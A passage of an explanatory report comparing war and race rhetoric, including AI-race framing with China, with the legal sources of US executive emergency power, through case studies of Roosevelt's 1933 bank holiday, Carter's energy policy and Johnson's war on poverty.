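# Rhetorical wars, the AI race and executive emergency power

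## War language and emergency authority: what is being compared

A rhetorical war is a policy campaign that a government calls a war although it is fighting no armed enemy. American presidents have announced such wars on poverty, crime and drugs, and have used the language of war about the Depression of the 1930s and the waste of energy in the 1970s. Governments now describe artificial intelligence (AI) development as a race or an arms race, usually with China, and claim powers over chips, electricity supply and AI companies. Critics of the older campaigns argue that war language shifts power from the legislature to the executive. Whether their criticism applies to AI depends on exactly what they claim and on how emergency powers work in American law.

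David Davenport and Gordon Lloyd set out the criticism at book length in *How Public Policy Became War* (2019). In an extract for the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University where Davenport was a fellow, they conclude that wars on domestic problems generally do not solve them. They also conclude that these wars obstruct better policies, increase executive power at the expense of Congress, often use negative and destructive imagery, and never end.

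In this account, the damage begins when a president declares war on a problem, "seizes the initiative" and asks for commitment before anyone has seen a proposal. The declaration implies that the government already understands the problem and has little reason to study alternatives, so discussion turns to how much money and energy to spend. The president acts as commander in chief in a field where Congress would normally lead. Congress may approve the money, but the spending is spread across dozens of agency budgets with no single line for the war, which makes oversight hard. Nobody is responsible for declaring the war over. Davenport traces the pattern to Franklin Roosevelt. According to the Hoover Institution's (2019) summary of an interview with Davenport, Roosevelt shifted power away from the states as well as from Congress.

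The argument is plausible but loose. Davenport and Lloyd concede that Jimmy Carter's "moral equivalent of war" on energy consumption had less effect than other such declarations, so the words alone are evidently not enough. Rhetorical war and national emergency are also hardly related in law, though Davenport and Lloyd call the emergency war's "close cousin". A speech declaring war on poverty changes nobody's rights or duties, while a declared emergency can change both on the day it is published. Presidential power also grew after the 1930s in fields where nobody spoke of war, so its growth during a rhetorical war does not prove that the rhetoric caused it.

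### Attention, statutes and emergency authority

"More executive power" can mean at least three things. One is attention and control of the agenda, which a president gains when he gets Congress, the press and the agencies to work on his chosen problem. This gives him no new legal power, and he loses the advantage when the public turns to something else.

If Congress responds with an act that creates an agency, a grant programme or a criminal penalty, the executive gains statutory powers that can last for decades. But Congress votes for these powers, can attach conditions to them, and can later repeal them or stop funding them.

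Emergency authority is legal power that bypasses ordinary procedure and that the executive may use only after finding that there is an emergency or a national-defence need. Congress wrote the laws that grant this power, often long ago and with other crises in mind, and the president can use them without a new vote in Congress.

Davenport and Lloyd mostly describe agenda control that results in hurried legislation. Congress still votes on that legislation, even if it debates it badly, so the complaint that presidents govern without Congress is much stronger where the president uses emergency authority.

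### The National Emergencies Act

Many constitutions let a head of state take vast powers in an emergency, including the power to suspend rights. The American system differs on paper. Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that the president's emergency powers come primarily from Congress, not the Constitution. They are usually justified by the need for speed. Michigan Public (2025) describes emergency authority as temporarily strengthening the executive during crises that move too fast for Congress to respond.

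Keeping emergency powers temporary has long been difficult. The journalist Becky Little recounts that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including the bank emergency Roosevelt had declared forty years earlier. Congress ended all four and passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which was supposed to set regular procedures for future emergencies.

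To declare a national emergency, the president issues a proclamation, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026) notes that the National Emergencies Act does not define "national emergency", require specific findings or provide for court review. The energy emergency declared in January 2025 required no more paperwork than one declared in response to an attack would have.

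The 1976 Act grants no emergency powers. For the proclamation to have legal effect, the president must name the provisions in other statutes under which he or his officers will act. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, has compiled a list of about 150 such provisions. An earlier edition separated 123 powers that a presidential declaration could make available from 13 that required a declaration by Congress. Many of these provisions carry their own conditions, and courts usually find something to enforce in those conditions rather than in the Act. Some emergency provisions require only a finding by an agency official, not a presidential declaration. Kranz observes that a declaration then signals that the president wants the agency to use them.

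An emergency lapses after one year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. The notice can be brief, as in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergencies With Respect to the Southern Border* (2026), in which President Trump extended an emergency on 12 January 2026 that he had declared on his first day in office. President Carter declared the oldest emergency still in force, which concerns Iranian government property, on 14 November 1979. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records its continuation in November 2025.

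Congress meant to be able to end an emergency without the president's consent, so the 1976 text let the two chambers do so by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which concerned a House vote to deport a student the executive had allowed to stay, the Supreme Court held that Congress may alter legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. That reasoning also ruled out ending emergencies by concurrent resolution, and in 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress therefore needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to end an emergency against the president's will. At a November 2025 hearing quoted by Kranz, Justice Neil Gorsuch called the result "a one-way ratchet".

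In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to obtain money that Congress had refused him for a wall on the Mexican border. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution, and the emergency stayed in force until his successor revoked it in 2021. The National Emergencies Act also directs each chamber to consider every six months whether an emergency should continue. Congress has largely ignored this duty, as Davenport and Lloyd complain; they counted thirty emergencies in force when they wrote. Their phrase "never end" describes declared emergencies rather well, but the war metaphor has little to do with why they last, which is because of a voting rule and a court decision.

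### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Presidents declare most emergencies to use a single statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It lets the president regulate a wide range of economic transactions once he has declared an emergency. Casey and Rennack (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, describe it as an offshoot of the Trading with the Enemy Act and place it at the centre of the modern American sanctions system.

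Two limits on IEEPA matter for the comparison with AI. The threat must be "unusual and extraordinary", and it must come wholly or largely from abroad. *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs* (National Law Review, 2026) summarises the powers as blocking, prohibiting or restricting certain foreign-related transactions. A president could not have used IEEPA to fight poverty, but can use it against a foreign company or an American company's dealings with one.

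In 2025 President Trump tried to extend IEEPA to tariffs, citing emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, on the scope of the power. Hickey (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* that the Court held that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. So a declaration that is nearly impossible for Congress to end may still achieve little if the statute behind it does not grant the power the president wants.

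### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 requires only a judgement about national defence, not a declared emergency. Congress passed it in the first months of the Korean War. It modelled many provisions on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025), Congress's research staff. In 1953 Congress let four of the Act's original seven titles lapse, ending the powers to requisition property, fix prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer and real-estate credit. The other three titles are still in use.

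Title I lets the government require a company to accept a federal contract and perform it ahead of other work. The president may do this when he "deems [it] necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", a standard that leaves a court little to examine. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market.

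Title III covers loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies for production that national defence requires. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for activities under the Act since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The Department of Defense requested about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone. Before using Title III, the president must normally issue a formal determination, and he must notify Congress of loans that exceed $50 million in total. During a declared national emergency, he may waive that notice. A proclamation under the National Emergencies Act can therefore remove a check in the Defense Production Act, even though the president can use that Act without a proclamation.

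Title VII contains the definitions and several other powers. The Conference Board, a business research group, singles out the president's powers to order assessments of an industry's capacity and to arrange voluntary company agreements that might otherwise break antitrust law. Through the assessments, the government can find out what private companies have and what they are doing with it.

Presidents of both parties have used the Defense Production Act for vaccines, munitions, clean energy and minerals. In October 2026 President Trump announced up to $150 million of Title III money for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a wartime law has become a general-purpose tool of presidential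 intervention under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". The range of uses supports this claim, but it is less clear that presidents took this power from Congress. Congress supplied the money and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, has generally supported the Act's use. During the pandemic some members urged the president to invoke it faster.

Congress also has a form of control over the Defense Production Act that it lacks over declared emergencies, because most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. Recent renewals have been short. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes an extension from 30 January to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill then moved the date to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing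 Extensions*, 2026). President Trump signed the bill on 2 September, but at the end of November Congress had still not agreed on what should follow it, as Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*.

A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 and allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. The change would be a restriction in a way, but because the president alone decides when a national emergency exists, it might lead to more declarations rather than fewer priority orders.

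### The steel seizure case

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) concerned the limits of presidential power in an undeclared war. That April, with American troops fighting in Korea, steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman feared for the supply of munitions and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorised the order. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving the president a power of seizure in labour disputes. The Defense Production Act then still allowed requisition under certain conditions, but the government had not met them and told the Court that the procedure was too slow. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

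Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the majority and wrote separately. His opinion has since become the standard test, and it sorts presidential acts by what Congress has done:

- Where Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest. He has his own constitutional powers and everything that Congress can delegate.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president can rely only on his own. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
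- Where the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". Jackson put the steel seizure here.

Justice Jackson's criteria for presidential power in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952) do not include war language. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman even though he was commander in chief during an actual war. Jackson remarked that the framers of the Constitution probably suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

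His test explains why statutes such as IEEPA and the Defense Production Act are so valuable to a president. A president who can cite a suitable statute can claim that his legal authority is at its strongest, without having to argue that the crisis itself gives him power. Opponents then have to show that the statute does not authorize the action, as the importers did in the tariff case.

### Securitization and its audience

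The law sets out what a president may do after a declaration, but it does not explain why the public and Congress put up with it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde proposed an answer in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their theory, "security" is something people do with words. A speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a state, an economy or a way of life, and demands measures outside normal politics. They call this a securitizing move, which becomes securitization only if an audience accepts it.

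The claim is accepted when it gains enough support to make emergency measures legitimate, even if the government does not adopt them. Acceptance is more likely when the speaker has authority and when the threat resembles things that people already fear, such as tanks at a border. Critics have objected that the theory is vague about who the audience is, since voters, legislators, generals and judges may all count and may disagree.

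*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) applies the theory to AI with an example from Europe. American officials have presented European reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Whether this move succeeds depends on European companies, publics and policymakers, some of whom have had good commercial experience with the hardware and may trust that experience more than the warning. Max offers the example as an illustration, without data on who was persuaded.

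American emergency law does not fit easily with the condition that an audience must accept the speaker's claim, because a proclamation takes effect on publication whether or not anybody believes it. One way to reconcile the two is to say that Congress accepted such claims in advance, on behalf of later audiences, through laws passed in 1950, 1976 and 1977. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde allow for something similar when they write that the response to a recurring threat can become institutionalised, as in national defence. An unconvinced audience then matters later, when judges, companies or a new president decide whether to go along with the proclamation.

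### War, arms race and race

Rhetorical wars use the language of war, while AI is mostly described as a race or an arms race. A war has an enemy, and calls for unity and sacrifice until one side is beaten. A race has a rival whom nobody needs to harm. The faster runner wins, so people can use the word to argue for speed and against anything that slows a country down, including regulation. In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to each other. There is no finish line, and both sides may end up poorer and less safe. The three terms have different implications, and experiments can test whether listeners also respond to them differently.

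This report uses "race framing" to mean describing AI development as a contest that one side will win. Arms-race framing goes further and treats AI itself as a weapon or a source of military advantage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that these scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, whereas an arms race concerns particular weapons. Many of them prefer the term "technology race", but accept that an arms race is possible in military applications of AI.

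The objection concerns only the label and is no reason to worry less about the competition. Hatz discusses a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma of nuclear rivalry with the uncertainty of a patent race, in which the reward goes to whoever finishes first. Even if AI is not a weapon, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous in this model, and investing in safety can raise the risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

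Neither "war" nor "race" triggers any statute, but describing AI as a race with China brings it closer to the foreign threat that IEEPA requires, because the race, unlike poverty, involves a foreign government. Arms-race framing also presents AI as a matter of national defence, which is the finding on which the Defense Production Act rests. A president who talks about AI in these terms is already using much of the language needed for a formal determination, but he must still make that determination, and the statute must still grant the power.

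A comparison between a speech of 1933 and an order about AI in 2026 therefore has to keep the language apart from the law. It turns on five questions:

1. What words did the government use: war, race, arms race or emergency?
2. What power did it claim, if it claimed any beyond the public's attention?
3. What was the legal source: a new act of Congress, a standing emergency statute, or the president's own constitutional authority?
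4. On whom did the power fall: agencies, citizens, domestic companies or foreigners?
5. Did the power survive the courts, Congress and the next president?

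## The Depression in 1933 and the energy shortage in 1977

Franklin Roosevelt in 1933 and Jimmy Carter in 1977 both compared an economic problem to a war. Two days after taking office, Roosevelt closed every bank in the country under a law from the First World War, and Congress approved his action later that week. Carter waited almost nineteen months for his main energy laws, which left out the tax at the centre of his proposal. The House later rejected his plan for rationing gasoline, and a court and then Congress stopped his fee on imported oil. Both presidents were Democrats whose party held at least two-thirds of the House, so party strength does not explain the difference.

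### Roosevelt closes the banks

By late winter 1933, more than 11,000 of the country's 24,000 banks had failed, according to the National Archives' *FDR's First Inaugural Address Declaring 'War' on the Great Depression*. Governors in state after state were closing the remaining banks to stop bank runs.

In his inaugural address on 4 March, Roosevelt said he hoped the normal balance between president and Congress would be adequate. If Congress failed to act and the emergency continued, he said, he would ask it for "broad executive power" to fight the emergency like a war, equal to what a president would hold during an invasion. The National Archives quotes the request without the condition, which makes it sound more immediate than it was. Time's *We Must Act*, a report of the ceremony, includes both the request and the condition. Roosevelt never made the request, and his advisers had already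 found a power he could use without asking Congress.

The historian William Leuchtenburg reconstructed their search in "The New Deal and the Analogue of War" (1964), an essay in a collection edited by John Braeman, Robert Bremner and Everett Walters. In the spring of 1932, before the Democrats had nominated Roosevelt, his advisers commissioned a memorandum on presidential war powers. In January 1933 Roosevelt asked one of them, the economist Rexford Tugwell, whether the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 could support a ban on gold exports. Congress had passed the act six months after the United States entered the First World War, to control dealings between Americans and foreign countries, and had amended it so often that it was unclear how much of it remained in force. Thomas Walsh, Roosevelt's choice for attorney general, promised to quiet his doubts and find the authority if the president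 needed it. Walsh died just before the inauguration. His replacement, Homer Cummings, found that the act was still in force.

Herbert Hoover, the outgoing president, had considered using the same law in his last weeks, but he wanted Roosevelt's agreement first and did not get it.

Roosevelt's *Proclamation 2039* (1933), issued at one in the morning on Monday 6 March, declared that hoarding at home and currency speculation abroad had created a national emergency. It suspended all banking until the end of Thursday. The order covered national banks, state banks, savings banks, building and loan associations and credit unions. Depositors could not withdraw their money unless the Treasury allowed an exception, and a wilful violation could bring a fine of $10,000 and ten years in prison. Roosevelt cited as his authority section 5(b) of the 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act, which let the president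 regulate or prohibit foreign exchange dealings and the export or hoarding of gold and currency. The proclamation gave the Act's date but not its title, and it did not use the word "war".

The legal basis was weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers* (1996) notes that the Act, by its terms, seemed intended only for wartime use, and Congress had formally ended the war with Germany in 1921. Tugwell, who had worked on the proclamation, called it "this rather doubtful executive act" in his diary.

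Roosevelt had called Congress into special session for noon on 9 March, twelve hours before the bank closure was due to end. The bill before Congress was largely the work of Treasury staff who had served under Hoover, according to Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*. In the House, the new Speaker, Henry Rainey, recalled that both parties had supported the war measures of 1917 and told members they were now "engaged in another war". The House passed the bill on a voice vote after thirty-eight minutes of debate, by Leuchtenburg's count.

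Senators did not have printed copies when the bill came before them. According to the Congressional Record (1933), Peter Norbeck of South Dakota warned that the Senate was liable to get into trouble if it wrote banking law in an hour, though he did not object. Huey Long of Louisiana complained that he had been trying "all night and all day" to find out what was in the bill. Yet Long's amendment would have given Roosevelt more power, by letting him admit any state bank to the Federal Reserve System on whatever terms he chose. The amendment failed, and the Senate passed the bill 73 to 7. Roosevelt signed it at 8:30 that evening and two hours later extended the bank holiday until further notice, according to Financial History (2023).

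### A wartime law becomes an emergency law

The Emergency Banking Act repaired Roosevelt's legal position. Congress "approved and confirmed" everything he had done under section 5(b) since 4 March, and everything he might do under it later. It also rewrote the section so that a president could use it in wartime or "during any other period of national emergency declared by the President", and removed the 1917 text's exemption for credit in transactions wholly within the United States. Together, the changes to the section extended a wartime power over dealings with foreigners to peacetime dealings among Americans.

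Annotations to the federal banking code, reproduced in DrugSense's online library, show how courts treated the closure. One court held that the 1917 Act had not authorised the bank holiday but that Congress had cured the defect. In 1939 a federal appeals court upheld the closing of a national bank as a reasonable step in a financial emergency. Under Justice Jackson's test from the 1952 steel seizure case, Roosevelt's legal position was weak from Monday to Thursday and about as strong as it could be from Thursday night.

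Congress did not define "national emergency" or set an end date for the new power, and presidents found further uses for it. Roosevelt barred private ownership of gold coin and bullion, a ban Congress did not lift until the 1970s. The Treasury kept licensing ordinary banking business until Truman, also citing section 5(b), found this no longer necessary in *Amending Proclamations March 6 and March 9 1933 and Executive Order*. During the Cold War, section 5(b) became the basis for economic sanctions on North Korea, China, Cuba and North Vietnam. When Congress wrote the National Emergencies Act in 1976, the State Department asked it to leave out section 5(b) because the government had no other legal basis for those sanctions.

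In December 1977 Congress passed IEEPA for peacetime emergencies and restricted section 5(b) to wartime again. It let presidents keep the existing sanctions by renewing them each year. The Treasury formally cancelled the bank proclamations in 1982. Members of the militia movement later called the banking law the "War Powers Act of 1933" and argued that the government had declared war on its own people and never stopped ruling by emergency. The Congressional Research Service replied that the declared emergency had lost its effect and that Congress had undone the 1933 amendment. The militia movement's claim was false by the 1990s, but presidents had been able to use section 5(b) in peacetime for more than forty-four years before Congress restricted it.

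This is good evidence for the critics of war language, though it concerns the drafting of a law as much as speech. The power lasted because Congress wrote "any other period of national emergency" into a statute and set no time limit. War talk probably helped the House pass those words in thirty-eight minutes, but a banking panic and a midnight deadline might have been enough.

### What the comparison with war built

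Leuchtenburg makes the larger claim that there was "scarcely a New Deal act or agency" that owed nothing to the First World War. He distinguishes the image of the Depression as an enemy from the economic mobilisation of 1917 and 1918, when the federal government fixed prices, ran the railways, allocated materials and settled labour disputes. People in the 1930s usually conflated the two, but some used the image without wanting to revive the wartime measures, and a few favoured the measures without describing the Depression as an enemy.

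There is extensive evidence that the New Deal drew on the agencies and policies of the First World War. The National Recovery Administration, which drew up codes of wages, prices and output with each industry, followed the model of the War Industries Board of 1917. General Hugh Johnson, who headed the Administration, had been the army's liaison with that board. The right to bargain collectively, which Congress wrote into the recovery law of 1933, restated principles of the wartime labour board. The Tennessee Valley Authority grew out of a wartime nitrate and power project. The Civilian Conservation Corps put unemployed young men to work in the forests. The army ran its camps and issued the men clothing left over from the war.

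Hoover and Roosevelt both compared the Depression to a war, but they used the comparison to support different policies. Hoover made it constantly, and an aide recalled that he pictured himself as a commanding officer at headquarters. He remembered the war, however, as a time of voluntary cooperation led by business, and he resisted large federal spending. He did agree to revive one wartime agency as the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent to banks and businesses and took over much of the staff, and even the loan forms, of its 1918 predecessor. Roosevelt used the same language to support a much larger programme, but at first he also used it to seek budget cuts, asking in March 1933 for wide powers to reduce federal spending, including veterans' benefits. A Kentucky congressman told fellow Democrats that opposing the president would be like starting a mutiny in the face of a foreign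 foe. Congress agreed after two days of debate, and some members who disliked the bill were afraid to resist it.

That episode is the clearest sign in Leuchtenburg's essay that the wartime language itself had an effect. He found other signs in the recovery campaign. Officials called businessmen who stayed out "slackers", the wartime insult for men who dodged the draft, and Johnson told the unions that the country could not tolerate strikes. In the summer of 1933, a group of agricultural officials protested that Johnson was too fond of recalling how neighbours had pushed cars into the ditch on "gasless Sundays" during the war. The recovery act gave the president the power to license businesses, but Johnson never used it. He doubted whether the courts would uphold direct orders, and he relied on publicity and social pressure instead.

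The comparison was also a poor guide to economic policy. In 1917 the government was buying enormous quantities of goods and had to ration scarce materials, whereas in 1933 factories stood idle for lack of customers. The economist Paul Douglas pointed out at the time that a regulatory board without government purchasing behind it would be "operating in a void". The recovery agencies often restrained output and raised prices, nearly the opposite of what the war agencies had done.

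War language also did not protect the programme in court. In *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935) the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the industrial codes, and Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that extraordinary conditions do not create or enlarge constitutional power. Roosevelt complained that Congress had given the executive far greater power during the war than in 1933. The following year his administration considered using the war power to regulate working hours and decided that it could not. According to Leuchtenburg, the crisis mood had passed by then and references to war had become "purely rhetorical". The campaign's best-known product lasted two years, but an obscure amendment to the 1917 Act survived into the 1970s.

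### Carter's moral equivalent of war

Carter's first energy emergency went much like Roosevelt's emergency in 1933. The winter of 1976–77 was so cold that natural gas ran short, and factories and schools closed. On 26 January 1977, six days after his inauguration, Carter asked Congress for temporary power to move gas between pipelines. He signed the Emergency Natural Gas Act on 2 February and declared a natural gas emergency the same day.

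Carter gave the speech for which people remember his energy policy on 18 April 1977, after the cold had passed. He admitted to a television audience that the energy crisis "has not yet overwhelmed us", but said it would if the country did not act quickly. The effort ahead, he said, would be the "moral equivalent of war", except that Americans would be uniting to build and not to destroy. The phrase came from the philosopher William James, who in 1910 had proposed drafting young men to fight nature instead of other nations. New Dealers had used it too. Tugwell recommended looking for moral equivalents of war, and observers saw the Civilian Conservation Corps as the army James had imagined.

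Two days later he presented his plan to Congress. Its main measure was a tax that would raise the price of American oil to the world level, with the proceeds going back to the public. He also proposed a standby tax on gasoline, a tax on inefficient cars, new price rules for natural gas and a shift by industry from oil and gas to coal. He did not ask for emergency authority. Nearly everything in the plan required Congress to pass ordinary laws, and much of it would make fuel more expensive for voters.

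The House dropped the gasoline tax from Carter's energy plan and passed the rest on 5 August 1977 by 244 votes to 177. The Senate split the package into separate bills, fought for weeks over natural gas prices and rejected the oil tax. Negotiations between the chambers took up most of the following year. On 13 October 1978 House leaders kept the surviving parts together by 207 votes to 206, and Carter signed five acts on 9 November. The laws were substantial, and one opened the electricity grid to independent producers, but Congress had treated the plan like any other contested economic bill.

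In 1979 the revolution in Iran cut the world's oil supply, and Carter turned to standby powers. An energy act of 1975 allowed the president to ration gasoline in a severe shortage, but only under a plan that both chambers had approved in advance. The Senate approved Carter's plan by 58 votes to 39 on 9 May. The House rejected it the next day, 246 to 159, while drivers in California were queuing for fuel. Many members thought the plan's formula would leave their districts short. Congress did accept another plan under the same act, and from July Carter used it to limit heating and cooling in most non-residential buildings.

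Congress then made rationing easier to prepare by passing a law, which Carter signed in November 1979, that let a new plan stand unless Congress passed a resolution against it. Congress passed no such resolution against his second plan, so it stood in the summer of 1980, but neither he nor any later president put it into effect.

Carter also returned to the language of mobilisation. In July 1979 he asked for an Energy Mobilization Board that could cut through delays to energy projects, and compared it to the War Production Board of the Second World War. The House sent the bill back to committee on 27 June 1980 by 232 votes to 131, which killed it.

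Carter's boldest use of executive power was the oil import fee. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and in 1976 the Supreme Court upheld oil import fees under it. On 2 April 1980 Carter proclaimed a fee of $4.62 a barrel. Accompanying rules would shift the whole cost onto gasoline, adding about ten cents a gallon whether the oil was foreign or American. On 13 May, two days before drivers were due to start paying, a federal district judge in Washington blocked the fee in *Independent Gasoline Marketers Council v. Duncan*. He held that a law about imports did not let the president put a general charge on gasoline to reduce driving. The government lost on the scope of the statute, as it did in the 2026 tariff case.

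Without waiting for the appeal, Congress attached a repeal of the fee to a bill raising the federal debt limit. Carter vetoed the bill on 5 June. The House voted 335 to 34 to override the veto the same day, and the Senate followed on 6 June by 68 to 10.

### Energy as a strategic material

On 30 June 1980, less than four weeks after that override, Carter signed the Energy Security Act. Most attention went to the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which the act created to subsidise substitutes for oil and which Congress abolished a few years later. A short provision that has lasted much longer amended the Defense Production Act to designate energy as a "strategic and critical material".

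Davenport and Lloyd write in their Hoover Institution extract that Carter's speech turned energy consumption into a matter of national security. As a description of the law, that fits the 1980 amendment better than the 1977 speech. The amendment's designation put energy in the same class as the minerals and industrial goods whose supply the government could support for national defence, so the government didn't have to argue each time that energy belonged there.

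Congress specified that the designation gave the president no new authority over the "mandatory allocation or pricing" of any fuel or of electricity. In the same month, Congress overturned Carter's charge on gasoline, refused him a mobilisation board and widened a defence statute in a way that favoured producers. It was much more willing to let the president support the supply of energy than to let him control how much energy Americans used or what they paid for it. The provision is still law and is part of the background to the energy determinations that President Trump made under the Act in 2026.

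### Why the results differed

Roosevelt had a statute ready partly because his advisers had looked for one for nearly a year and his candidate for attorney general had promised in advance to read it favourably. Carter had statutes as well. When Iranians took American diplomats hostage in November 1979, he used the new IEEPA within days to freeze Iranian government property. The freeze was clearly within the statute and fell on a foreign government. In 1980 he stretched the trade law to impose a charge on gasoline, much as Roosevelt had stretched the 1917 Act. That charge was not clearly within the trade law, and it did not fall on a foreign government. A ready statute evidently lets a president act first, but Congress can still decide whether the action lasts. It ratified Roosevelt's doubtful reading in four days and repealed Carter's fee in about nine weeks. Because the two presidents used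 different laws for different purposes, the comparison cannot show how either Congress would have treated the other president's claim.

Anyone with a deposit could see the banks collapsing in 1933, whereas Carter was asking for sacrifices against a shortage he expected in the future. His own record suggests this difference mattered. Congress gave him emergency power over natural gas within a week in the winter of 1977, but took until the autumn of 1978 to finish work on the energy plan he announced in April 1977. Yet the House voted down rationing during a real shortage. A visible crisis may help a president gain power only when that power promises relief to the people who are suffering. The bank holiday offered depositors a chance of getting their savings back, and the gas law moved fuel to places that had run out. Rationing and the import fee imposed burdens that drivers could calculate.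 Two presidencies are too few to separate the effect of a crisis's visibility from the effect of who bears its burdens.

Roosevelt had signs of political support in 1933 before Congress voted. This matters because saying he had a willing Congress explains little if the only evidence is how it voted. Weeks before the inauguration, Alf Landon, the Republican governor of Kansas, asked why the president should not have the same powers "in this bitter peacetime battle" as in war. Al Smith, the 1928 Democratic candidate, remarked, with approval or at least without alarm, that the country had put its Constitution on the shelf during the World War. Carter had no comparable support from the other party, and oil-producing and oil-consuming states disagreed about what his policy should be.

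The two Congresses were also not independent of each other, because some of the resistance Carter met was a reaction to what presidents had done with the powers Congress gave Roosevelt. Members of Congress in 1977 had lived through Vietnam and Watergate, and a Senate committee had recently shown them that Roosevelt's bank emergency was still formally in force. Congress had passed the National Emergencies Act the year before Carter's speech calling for the moral equivalent of war, and its 1975 energy law required the president to submit his rationing plan to Congress before using it. Eight months after the speech, Carter signed a bill that limited section 5(b) to wartime.

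## The war on poverty

Lyndon Johnson declared war on an economic problem, rather than comparing it to a war as Roosevelt and Carter did. In his *Annual Message to the Congress on the State of the Union* (1964), delivered on 8 January, seven weeks after John F. Kennedy's assassination made him president, Johnson said that his administration "declares unconditional war on poverty in America". He claimed no emergency authority, and the Economic Opportunity Act that Congress passed that summer gave him none, but it did give him a new office with a large budget and few rules about who should receive the money. His gain was organisational, came through an ordinary statute, and mainly reduced the power of states and cities.

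Little in the speech suggested this. Johnson said that the war would not be won in Washington and that state and local governments must support and direct the attack. He also promised a budget of $97.9 billion, about $500 million less than the current year's.

### The plan behind the declaration

Davenport and Lloyd write in their Hoover Institution extract that domestic wars begin "long on rhetoric and short on policy". Their description fits the winter of 1963–64. The historian Guian McKee, whose essay *Lyndon B. Johnson and the War on Poverty* is based on Johnson's recorded telephone calls, describes a planning group that had found little beyond old proposals until November 1963, when two of its members suggested community action. Under this approach, local organisations would plan services together with the people who used them. The idea came from work on youth gangs. The sociologists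 Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin had argued that gang members wanted much the same things as other Americans but lacked legitimate ways to get them.

The planners wanted a few demonstration projects to test whether community action worked. Johnson heard the proposal at his Texas ranch over Christmas, rejected it, and then accepted it on condition that they greatly expand it. Two days before the speech he told the civil rights leader Roy Wilkins that his planners were "pretty theoretical" and that he would need more practical plans. On 1 February he pressed Sargent Shriver, the director of the Peace Corps, into leading a task force to write the bill. Shriver and his deputy decided that community action alone could not support what the president had already promised, and the task force added several more programmes in about six weeks. The bill reached Congress on 16 March, almost ten weeks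 after the declaration.

### What the Economic Opportunity Act changed

The Act created the Office of Economic Opportunity, which Shriver directed. The departments of Labor and of Health, Education, and Welfare had both wanted to run the campaign, but budget officials feared that the old departments would smother it, according to the political scientist Ryan LaRochelle's *A Mission Without Precedent* (2023). The two departments received a few programmes, and the new office went into the Executive Office of the President, the agencies that work directly for him.

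About half of the money went to programmes with a direct chain of command from Washington, such as the Job Corps, which trained young people in residential camps, and the other half went to the Community Action Program. In *How Johnson Fought the War on Poverty*, the economists Bailey and Duquette (2014) identify three unusual features of the Community Action Program. The office could pay private non-profit organisations without sending the money through a state or city government. Local programmes had to allow the "maximum feasible participation" of the people they served. The Act divided most of the money among the states by formula, but the office could choose where to spend it within each state.

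The formula averaged a state's shares of the country's unemployed people, public assistance recipients and children in very poor families. Michigan's shares were 4.04, 3.89 and 2.72 per cent, so it was due 3.55 per cent of the money. But the formula did not cover about a fifth of the community action funds, and Shriver could move a state's unused allotment elsewhere. Mississippi received only about 3 per cent of its allotment in the first fiscal year.

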